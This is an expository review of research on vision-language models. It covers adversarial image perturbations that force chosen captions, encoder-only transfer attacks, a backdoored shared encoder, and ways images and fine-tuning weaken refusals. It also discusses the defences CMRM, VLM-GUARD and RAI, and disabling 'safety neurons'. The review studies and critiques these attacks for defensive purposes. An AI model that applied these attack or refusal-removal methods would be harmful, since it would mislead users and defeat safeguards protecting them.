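An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker's budget ε usually applies to the largest change in any one of them:

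‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 4/255, a stored value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. All the values can change by up to this much at once, and the result is still hard to tell from the original by eye.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the change that moves the encoder's features as far as possible:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker can choose a second image x′ with the desired content and try to imitate its features:

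minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Both searches use gradients, which show how a tiny change in each colour value would affect the quantity of interest. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train networks, but they adjust the weights instead of the image.

### Why random noise misses what a calculation finds

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the model's output if they all push the output in the same direction.

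Suppose a simplified model computes a single score, a weighted sum of all the colour values in the image. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, with positive and negative signs scattered at random, and let the budget be 4/255. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one, so every change increases the score:

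338,688 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 53

Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each value by the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in score is only

√338,688 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.09

The shift of 53 is √338,688, or about 582, times what random noise of the same strength typically produces. To match it, the noise would have to be 582 times stronger, changing each value by about nine times the full range from black to white, which no image can hold. A completely white image would typically score only about 6 points from zero in this model, so the shift is also far larger than the picture's own contribution.

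Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this square-root rule holds, up to a constant, for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. Their estimates closely matched the behavior of the image networks of the time. They also showed that an attacker doesn't need full control of the image. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the possible directions needs a change only about ten times larger than the smallest one that works with full control.

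Tests with random noise can therefore miss the weakness entirely. *VLM-RobustBench* found that most mild image damage reduced accuracy very little, but this doesn't show that the same models would withstand a computed change. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that ordinary image classifiers coped with large random perturbations but failed under small adversarial ones. Training on noise doesn't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly altered images of handwritten digits, it still misclassified 86% of the attacked digits, compared with 89% for a similar network without this training.

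### Where the linear picture breaks down

In a linear model, one calculation finds the best change, because the weights are the same for every image. In a real network, the gradients shift as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep recalculating them.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which joins a CLIP encoder to a language model of 7 billion parameters. It does so through cross-attention layers, so it is a relative of the projection-based design and not an example of it. The attackers had access to all the weights. With a budget of just 1/255, the results on 100 photographs depended heavily on the number of rounds of calculation:

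| Rounds | Caption quality when any error will do | Exact chosen caption produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Caption quality here means the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human-written captions. On a larger set, OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 with clean images. One round did little harm, and getting an exact caption took hundreds or thousands of rounds.

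*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Many networks are linear only within small regions of the space of possible images, and their effective weights change at each boundary between regions. The study found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different regions, and that the attacker's direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction. It concludes that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false. The arithmetic still shows how small coordinated changes can have a large effect, but it can't predict how large the effect will be in a given VLM.

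A 500-round attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 84.0 to 9.6, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it to 1.7. Randomly shuffled human captions scored about 3.0, so at 4/255 the model's captions scored worse than human captions for the wrong photographs. Targeted attacks made the model output a short instruction to reset a password in 52% of cases at 1/255 and in every case at 4/255. They made it output a longer false claim about vaccination in 4% of cases at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

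### Why access to the encoder can be enough

Schlarmann and Hein calculated their changes through the entire model, but an attacker might need only the encoder of a projection-based VLM. In LLaVA-1.5, everything the backbone receives about an image comes from H = P(E(x)). If an attacked photograph of a dog had exactly the same encoder features as a photograph of a lamp, the two images would produce identical visual tokens, and the backbone would answer every question about them in the same way. The attacker wouldn't need to know the projector, the language model or the user's question.

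In practice the features match only approximately, and the backbone may respond to the remaining difference. A model like Qwen3-VL is harder to fool completely this way because it takes features from several encoder layers, and all of them would have to match.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They calculated image changes on public encoders, including CLIP and BLIP, then gave the altered images to complete models such as LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. In one example, BLIP-2 described an altered image of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car. With MiniGPT-4, the false content persisted through follow-up questions, as one would expect if the error entered before the conversation began.

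In their measurements of one version of CLIP, the similarity between a clean image and an unrelated target sentence averaged 0.14. An attacked image scored 0.57, higher than the 0.31 for a picture generated to illustrate the sentence.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested the shortcut on newer models, using 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs and calculating the changes from the vision encoder alone. They used a small language model to check whether the meaning of the VLM's description had changed or, in the targeted attacks, whether the description matched the second photograph.

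| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Any wrong description (13/255) | Chosen description (13/255) | Chosen description (51/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

An attacker can thus disrupt FastVLM's description almost every time using only the vision encoder, which holds 1.6% of the model's parameters. Working through the encoder is also much faster. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the calculation took about 100 seconds, while one through the full model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

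These budgets are much larger than the ones that worked on OpenFlamingo. A change of 51 steps out of 255 is normally easy to see, although Zini and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. They report no comparison with random noise of the same size, so some of the untargeted successes may reflect damage that any noise would cause, or a judge with a low threshold for rating two descriptions as different. However, random noise rarely does this much harm, and it is very unlikely to explain why 41% of Granite-Vision's descriptions matched a randomly chosen second photograph.

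### One encoder in many products

An encoder-only attack is more worrying because developers reuse public encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses a frozen CLIP encoder, so an image computed using the public CLIP weights produces the same features in LLaVA-1.5 as on the attacker's computer, provided that both resize the image in the same way. One image could in principle mislead every product with that frozen encoder, whichever language model it uses.

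An attack designed on a public encoder may work less well on products that use that encoder. A developer may train the encoder further, as the Qwen Team did with SigLIP 2, so that its features no longer match the public version. Resizing or recompressing an uploaded image may remove part of the change. Two products may also take features from different layers of the same encoder, and even when the features are identical, different projectors and language models may respond to them differently.

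Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could reuse an image against any system with the same encoder, but they left testing transfer between models to future work. They could have tested it on the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which they say share an encoder. Earlier studies provide more direct evidence. Images that Zhao and colleagues computed on public encoders did mislead other models, though they stress that success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Dong and colleagues used open encoders to make images that Google's Bard described incorrectly. The attackers had no access to Bard's internals, so they evidently didn't need an exact copy of its encoder.

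Attackers can also tamper with a shared encoder before anyone builds a product with it. Jain and colleagues describe 2025 work by Liu and Zhang in which attackers planted a hidden fault in a vision encoder, causing models built on it to produce false descriptions. A repair to the encoder could spread in the same way. Some developers have trained encoders to resist adversarial changes, and the discussion of repairs covers how well this works.

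### Pushing features where the model erases them

An attacker with access to the whole model can do more damage with a smaller change. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason in the models' linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which stretches the input in some directions and shrinks it in others, by factors called singular values. When a singular value is close to zero, the layer almost erases the part of the input that lies in that direction.

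One might expect an attacker to use the directions that a layer amplifies. The study did the reverse and searched for image changes that push the internal features towards the nearly erased directions, so that information about the picture fades on its way through the model. The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs and budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording survives in order, compared each answer with the model's answer to the clean image. A score of 1 means identical text. At the largest budget, the averages were:

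| Model | Strongest of six other attacks | Spectral attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.291 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.221 |

The new method helped a lot on Qwen2.5-VL and modestly on LLaVA-1.5. On Gemma 3, the improvement was well within the variation between images.

Two further tests on Qwen2.5-VL support the proposed mechanism. Steering features towards the most amplified directions did little damage, and removing the spectral part of the objective weakened the attack. An attack with no spectral objective also moved features towards the nearly erased directions in some layers, though not in the attention layers.

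The explanation for the differences between models is less convincing. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of nearly erased directions. But by their count, 25% of its layers had a singular value below 0.001, compared with 28% for LLaVA-1.5 and 12% for Gemma 3. These figures are consistent with the small effect on Gemma 3 but don't explain the difference between the other two models.

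The near-zero score for Qwen2.5-VL also seems to show the model breaking down rather than an attacker controlling it. On average, about 20% of the words in an attacked answer matched the original answer, but these covered only 0.5% of the original, which suggests that many replies were just a few words long. At the lowest budgets, the change to the image is smaller than one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would alter the change. Results at these budgets show how sensitive the model is, but an attacker might not be able to deliver such an image.

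### Changing an answer is easier than choosing it

An attack can change the encoder's features without making the language model report what the attacker wants. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B report a coconut, but it did so for only 38 of them.

To find out why, they tracked the rank of the word "coconut" among the model's 152,064 vocabulary entries at each stage. Immediately after the projector, it had risen by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 successes and 3,619 places for a sample of 50 resistant images. By the backbone's last layer, it was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the successes but 1,580 places lower than normal for the resistant images. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines the outcome by amplifying the false signal in some cases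 and suppressing it in others.

This is reasonable evidence that the backbone plays a part, but it doesn't rule out a role for the encoder, because the signal had already risen further for the successful images when it reached the backbone. The grouping is also partly circular, since an image counted as resistant if an earlier stage of the attack, aimed at the encoder alone, had worked poorly. At one step of the answer, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, attacked or clean. This looks like a measurement error, since different photographs should shift the rank at least slightly. The study covers one model and one target word, and its layer measurements are correlational.

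A larger test found a much wider gap between how often attacks change an answer and how often they control it. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and attacked images, also at 16/255. A simple text comparison found a change in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model judged 46.6% to be substantially or completely different. Only 50 pairs (0.76%) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message, and two contained the message itself. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and its answers never changed. Its projector is one possible explanation.

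These results are compatible with the 100% success against OpenFlamingo because the attacks were very different. Schlarmann and Hein had access to the whole model and calculated a separate change for each image. Liu and Lao prepared one general-purpose image for each message and used a second network to transfer its features onto ordinary photographs, a step that lost part of the message. Their low success rate applies to that method, and a tailored attack could succeed more often. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested attacks without access to the target model, also found that large VLMs were much easier to mislead into an unrelated answer than into a chosen one.

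### False descriptions and lost refusals

An attack that makes a model call a tank an ambulance doesn't necessarily make the model more willing to help with something harmful. Jain and colleagues classify attempts to make the output false as integrity attacks, separately from jailbreaks. Of the 65 works in their survey, 20 mainly concern integrity and 21 mainly concern safety and jailbreaks.

The encoder-only and spectral tests used harmless requests to describe a picture, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals. Suppose a user types a request for dangerous instructions and attaches a photograph that the model mistakes for a kitten. The mistake doesn't change the words of the request, so it gives the model no obvious reason to comply. If the request instead refers to "the object in the picture" and the model mistakes a weapon for a kitchen tool, it may well answer, but about the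 kitchen tool. The mistake is more directly dangerous when the safety task is to recognise the image, as when a model screens uploads for violent content.

The attacker is often a different person too. Schlarmann and Hein considered a third party who tampers with an image that an honest user will later submit, so the change has to escape the user's notice. A user who wants to jailbreak a model supplies the image themselves and can alter it as visibly as they like. Schlarmann and Hein note that jailbreak studies from the same period used budgets of 16/255 or more, or no limit.

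Resistance to attacks that aim for a specific message doesn't prove resistance to jailbreaks. Liu and Lao counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained content related to a message chosen in advance. A jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers, so their success rate of 0.76% is weak evidence that the same models would keep refusing harmful requests.

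## Why can a language model that refuses in text comply when an image is added?

An image can weaken a model's refusals even without an adversarial perturbation. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests. Each request comes with a harmless photograph that isn't needed to answer it. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests when it received only the text and 61.5% when it also received the photograph. With a blank image instead of the photograph, the rate was still 56.9%. A blank image has no content for the encoder to misread, so misreading can't explain the increase.

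A VLM given an image differs from the original language model in two ways. Visual training has usually changed its weights, and its input includes visual tokens. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring compliance with harmful requests in the original language model, in the finished VLM with text alone, and in the finished VLM with an image. Any increase between the first two measurements comes from training, and any increase between the last two comes from the image. The VLSafe figures cover only the effect of the image.

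### Harmless training data can erode refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how further training affected Llama-2-7b-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained it for one pass on ordinary instruction data, then had GPT-4 judge its answers to harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. After Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%.

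A third test used LLaVA-Instruct, the visual conversation data from LLaVA's second training stage, and connected the language model to a CLIP encoder. The rate rose from 0% to 18.8%, so visual instruction tuning has much the same effect as other further training. It may do slightly more damage than Alpaca, but the tests used different system prompts, so a gap of under three points means little. The problem isn't limited to Llama, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca.

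Training a language model on visual data can weaken its refusals even after flagged harmful examples are removed. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a safety classifier over the text and an image filter over the pictures, and removed everything that either one flagged. They then turned Llama-2 Chat 7B into a VLM by training it on the remaining data. Its attack success rate on two text-only benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of the increase came from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On the other benchmark, SorryBench, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

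The model's general language ability barely changed, so the training hadn't simply damaged it. But the model also refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, it refused 68% before visual training and 19.6% after. A lower general tendency to refuse would explain both changes, though on XSTest it is an improvement.

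With images, the new VLM's attack success rate was 96.2%. This isn't directly comparable to the 54.4% for text, because the multimodal benchmarks contain different requests and the harmful content is often in the picture. The original language model couldn't take images, so there is no baseline for the image result.

More recent work examines which harmless training examples weaken a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that harmless examples erode safety when they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their effect on its weights. Its own experiments test when learning to answer harmless requests that a model initially refuses also leads it to answer harmful ones. This could be relevant to a model as cautious as Llama-2 Chat, though few of LLaVA's questions about everyday photographs would have prompted a refusal.

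*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. If so, training may leave the model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact, but stop that recognition from leading to a refusal. That would help explain why refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

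All of this applies only when training changes the backbone. If a developer freezes the backbone, a text-only request passes through the same weights as before, so the refusals should be unchanged. Any remaining loss of refusals must come from the visual input.

### Refusals may depend on the first few words

A fairly small amount of training can undo much of a model's safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Once an answer opens with a refusal, the model naturally continues refusing, because in ordinary writing "I cannot" is rarely followed by instructions.

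An invented example shows why this would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 99% of harmful requests, and gives a harmful answer in 60% of the cases where it opens any other way. It then answers 0.6% of harmful requests harmfully. If further training reduces the refusal openings to 70% and changes nothing else, that rate rises to 18%.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from language models that never had safety training. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi, Panda and colleagues made its answers begin with one of five stock refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few words at the start were therefore enough to produce most of the safe behaviour.

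They also compared the raw and safety-trained models at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and raw models assign to v as the token at position k, given the request and the harmful answer so far. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and Dₖ is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Dₖ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so after the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it much as the raw model would. Its rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the answer's opening.

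This follows from how developers train for safety. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions again changed most in the first few tokens. Visual instruction tuning doesn't use deliberately harmful data, so this result doesn't directly show the effect of that tuning. But nearly every response in LLaVA's training data starts by answering the question, and training on those responses makes the model more likely to start that way.

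Later studies suggest that this shallowness isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on safety examples in a planned order and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Total suppression over the answer was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where a shallow effect should have faded, it averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, although they are clear only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Recognition can therefore continue after refusal has failed, and some of the repairs try to close this gap between recognition and refusal.

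### Does an image move the model away from familiar inputs?

Most backbones learned to refuse from text-only training. One explanation for the lost refusals is that an image puts the backbone into internal states that this training never covered. Researchers often connect this with the modality gap, the separation between image and text representations in a shared vector space.

The relevant state is usually the one at the last input token. This token belongs to the text, but attention has mixed information from the visual tokens into its state. The model also uses this state to choose the first word of its answer, so a small shift in it could matter a lot if refusals depend on the opening words.

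Liu, Shang and colleagues recorded this state in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and the related model ShareGPT4V. They plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Inputs with an image formed one group, whether the image was a photograph, noise or blank, and inputs without an image formed another. This confirms that images shift the state, but it is weak evidence about refusals, because any model that can use images has to represent them somehow.

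To test whether the shift matters, they tried to reverse it. Their method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), estimates the shift by running the same request with and without a meaningless image:

h* = h(text, image) + α · [h(text) − h(text, meaningless image)]

Each h is the state of the last token at a given layer, and α sets the strength of the correction. One version computes the difference separately for each request, and a cheaper one uses a single direction estimated from a whole data set. (The paper's final formula subtracts the difference instead of adding it. This is probably a misprint, since its plots show the corrected states moving closer to the text-only ones.)

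Using a separate correction for each request lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2% and its score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 68.0% to 66.1%. The correction worked best when applied to all 32 layers. The single-direction version left an unsafe rate of 4.3% when applied to all layers and 16.9% when applied only to layers 5 to 24. Doubling the correction's normal strength made the model's output worse.

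*VLM-GUARD* (2025) presents a narrower version of the explanation, in which the image obscures the specific difference that refusal depends on. In its plots, harmful and harmless requests form fairly distinct groups when LLaVA receives text alone, but adding a blank image blurs the boundary between them.

Its correction starts from pairs of harmful and harmless text requests. For each pair, it subtracts the model's internal state on the harmless request from the state on the harmful one, then extracts the main directions of difference across the pairs. When the state for a new request points towards the harmful side, the method strengthens that part of the state. The paper also describes removing the same directions to reduce the influence of the image. These two operations seem to work against each other, and the main results cover only the combined method.

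Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image, so their results can be set side by side. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Requests | Study | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | Liu, Shang and colleagues | 1.9% | 56.9% | 1.2% |
| JailbreakLLMs | Liu, Shang and colleagues | 12.7% | 23.9% | 4.2% |
| MaliciousInstruct | *VLM-GUARD* | 15% | 34% | 6% |
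| MaliciousInstruct with jailbreaks | *VLM-GUARD* | 42% | 46% | 7% |

Even within one model, the increase from adding a blank image ranges from 11 percentage points on JailbreakLLMs to 19 on MaliciousInstruct and 55 on VLSafe. The studies used different judges, which may account for some of this variation. When the MaliciousInstruct requests also include a text jailbreak, the image adds four points, which is well within chance for 100 requests. The jailbreak had already overcome many refusals, so there were fewer left for the image to remove.

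### What a successful correction doesn't prove

In every row, the corrected model refused more often than it had with text alone. If the corrections had only cancelled the effect of the image, the rates should have returned to their text-only levels. When the input image and the meaningless image in CMRM's formula are both blank and α is 1, the two image terms cancel and leave h(text). The model should therefore have answered about 12.7% of the JailbreakLLMs requests, as it did with text alone, but it answered 4.2%. *VLM-GUARD* also reduced harmful answers to text-only requests from 15% to 4%, although there was no image to correct for.

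So the corrections probably promote refusal in general, as well as countering the shift. They show that changing these internal states changes whether the model refuses, but not that the image's shift removed the refusals, because a general push toward refusal could restore them whatever the cause.

A more convincing test would be the reverse experiment, in which the shift produced by the image is added to a text-only request. If the model then complied, but still refused when a random shift of the same size was added, this would be good evidence that the image's shift causes the model to comply.

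The usual checks on side effects don't answer the question either. CMRM's utility tests use ordinary questions about science and photographs, and *VLM-GUARD* mainly checks whether the replies are fluent. A model could pass both even if it had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest would be a better check, as it was for Llama-2 Chat.

### Does the image dilute the signs of danger?

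Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, propose that visual features mask signs of danger that the backbone would detect in text, an effect they call "risk signal dilution". On this view, the backbone has learned the concepts of fraud and violence, but the visual tokens for a picture of either lie too far from the embeddings of the corresponding words to trigger a refusal.

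The test measured the cosine similarity, layer by layer, between Qwen2-VL's visual tokens and the backbone's embeddings for a list of words associated with danger. The inputs were harmful requests carried partly or wholly by the picture. Similarity was lower when a jailbreak succeeded than when the model refused. The difference was small in the early layers and clear by the last one.

This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The attacks that succeeded may have used less explicit pictures, which would be both less similar to words for danger and more likely to get an answer. The growing difference in later layers might also result from the decision to refuse, if the backbone strengthens a danger signal once it has detected one.

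The intervention, Risk Awareness Injection (RAI), picks out the visual tokens that most resemble the danger words and moves them closer still:

v′ = v + Σₖ sₖ · uₖ / ‖uₖ‖

Here v is a visual token, uₖ is the embedding of a danger word, and sₖ is their cosine similarity. The sum includes only words whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The method changes tokens once, before the backbone's first layer. It changes very few of them because changing more harmed the model's perception without making it much safer.

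On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with related pictures, RAI reduced the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 7.5% to zero for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their scores on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, fell by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. If these results hold, they suggest that strengthening the danger signal in the visual tokens is enough to trigger refusals that the backbone can already produce.

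Results on a second benchmark, JailbreakV-28K, cast doubt on the idea that RAI restores evidence from the picture. The benchmark includes text jailbreaks paired with different kinds of images. With one type of jailbreak, LLaVA-1.6-7B's attack success rate was between 80.8% and 82.5% whether the image was noise, computer-generated, a natural photograph or blank. RAI reduced the rate for blank images from 82.0% to 6.6%. A blank image contains no harmful content to recover, so the injected signal must have worked as a general warning, at least in this case.

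Many of the published MM-SafetyBench figures also seem to be scaled from the original rates rather than measured separately. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rate after RAI is about 15.3% of the original rate in all 18 combinations of topic and image type. The figures for four competing defences are also fixed multiples of the original rates (0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30) for all three models. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely. In one case the original rate is 2.27%, which corresponds to one success in 44 requests, and the rate after RAI is 0.35%, which is less than one sixth of a success. The RAI results for LLaVA and Qwen don't follow a fixed ratio, but it would be unwise to rely on them until someone else has repeated the experiment.

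RAI, CMRM and *VLM-GUARD* are based on different explanations of the problem, and all three report attack rates of a few percent, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right. Many different internal changes may make a model refuse more, and only some of them would reverse the original cause.

### Does an image usually weaken refusals?

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training teaches a language model to refuse in response to linguistic cues in the training requests, including some harmless ones. This would explain why models refuse innocent questions that contain an alarming word. It also suggests a simpler reason why VLMs miss harmful pictures: a photograph contains no such words.

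The most detailed test of this idea is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They studied ten models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, six of them projection-based and four released as natively multimodal. They took 472 harmful goals that someone might pursue with a chatbot's help and tested each with every combination of eight image conditions and three types of text, for about 11,300 tests per model.

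The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful image, and pictures of the harmful request's own words in three styles of lettering. The text was either the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request about the activity in the picture. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. When the text was the harmful request, the refusal rates were:

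| Model | No image | Blank | Ordinary photo | Harmful image | Picture of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 91.5% | 81.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
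| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

Adding an image did not consistently weaken refusals in these ten models, although papers on LLaVA often state that any image, even a blank one, does so. A blank image lowered the refusal rate by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, with three models refusing more often, six less often and one as often as before. An ordinary photograph made seven of the ten refuse more often.

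Some models still have the weakness. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful image, so it answered about 65 more harmful requests. In roughly half of the replies that changed, the model mentioned the image before it complied, so the image may have made the request seem more legitimate. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusals fell from 79.2% to 67.8%, although Li and colleagues don't list it among the exceptions in their text. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 85.6% with text alone to 95.6% with a blank image.

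The researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused in text, which affects how far these results apply. This selection should make text-only refusal look unusually reliable, which favours the conclusion that images weaken it and makes the increases more notable. It also removes borderline requests, where an image might have more influence. LLaVA-1.5-7B was very reliable in text on VLSafe too, with a 1.9% unsafe rate, so the choice of requests alone probably doesn't explain why a blank image affected it so much more. Newer models may have had safety training that included images, but the study didn't test this.

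### When only the picture is harmful

Li and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse depends mainly on the text. The results for the other two types of question support this, with some qualifications.

The models usually did not refuse a harmless question paired with an unrelated harmful image. Nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused 41.6% of the time. Gemma 4 31B refused 17.4% of the harmless questions with a harmful image and 19.2% with an ordinary photograph, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two rates were also nearly equal. These two models may have been confused by the unrelated picture rather than reacting to harm. Qwen3-VL-32B did react more to harmful images, refusing 24.8% of the questions with a harmful image and 8.8% with an ordinary photograph.

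The request was neutral and referred to the activity shown, so any harm had to come from the picture. Refusal rates for harmful images ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V to 93.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained the harmful words, with the rate for InternVL3.5-8B rising from 57.8% to 89.2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models read the words in the image and respond to them as they would to typed text.

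That is plausible, but text also states the harmful aim outright, whereas a photograph may leave it open to interpretation. A person would probably object more often to the written version too. Four of the models refused about 90% of the time when shown only a harmful image, so they don't rely on words alone. The published tables don't give the refusal rate for ordinary photographs with the same request, which would show how many of these refusals were a reaction to harm.

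A refusal mechanism that depends on text can explain why a model misses harm shown only in a picture, but not why LLaVA complied on VLSafe, where the text contained all the harmful words. A shift in the backbone's internal state remains the better explanation for the VLSafe result. These may be two different failures, although researchers may have been looking for a single cause.

### Safety neurons for text and images

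Li and colleagues also looked for the parts of each backbone that cause refusals. They define a neuron as one number in a layer's internal state, which gives about a million candidates per model. They first used a simple classifier to narrow these to around 2,000 whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. This difference is only a correlation, so they then tested up to 500 of the top candidates, one at a time, by replacing each neuron's activity with its average value for harmless requests. They kept a neuron if this lowered the probability of a refusal significantly more than changing a control neuron did.

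Networks can often compensate for the loss of one part, so the researchers disabled the neurons they had found and ran the search twice more. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. Across the ten models, they found between 48 and 130 neurons in the search for text, an average of 88, or roughly 0.01% of the total.

Across the seven models tested, disabling these neurons lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average and changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 0.3 points. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate fell from 93.0% to 6.0%, but Qwen3.5-9B's fell only from 98.3% to 90.3%.

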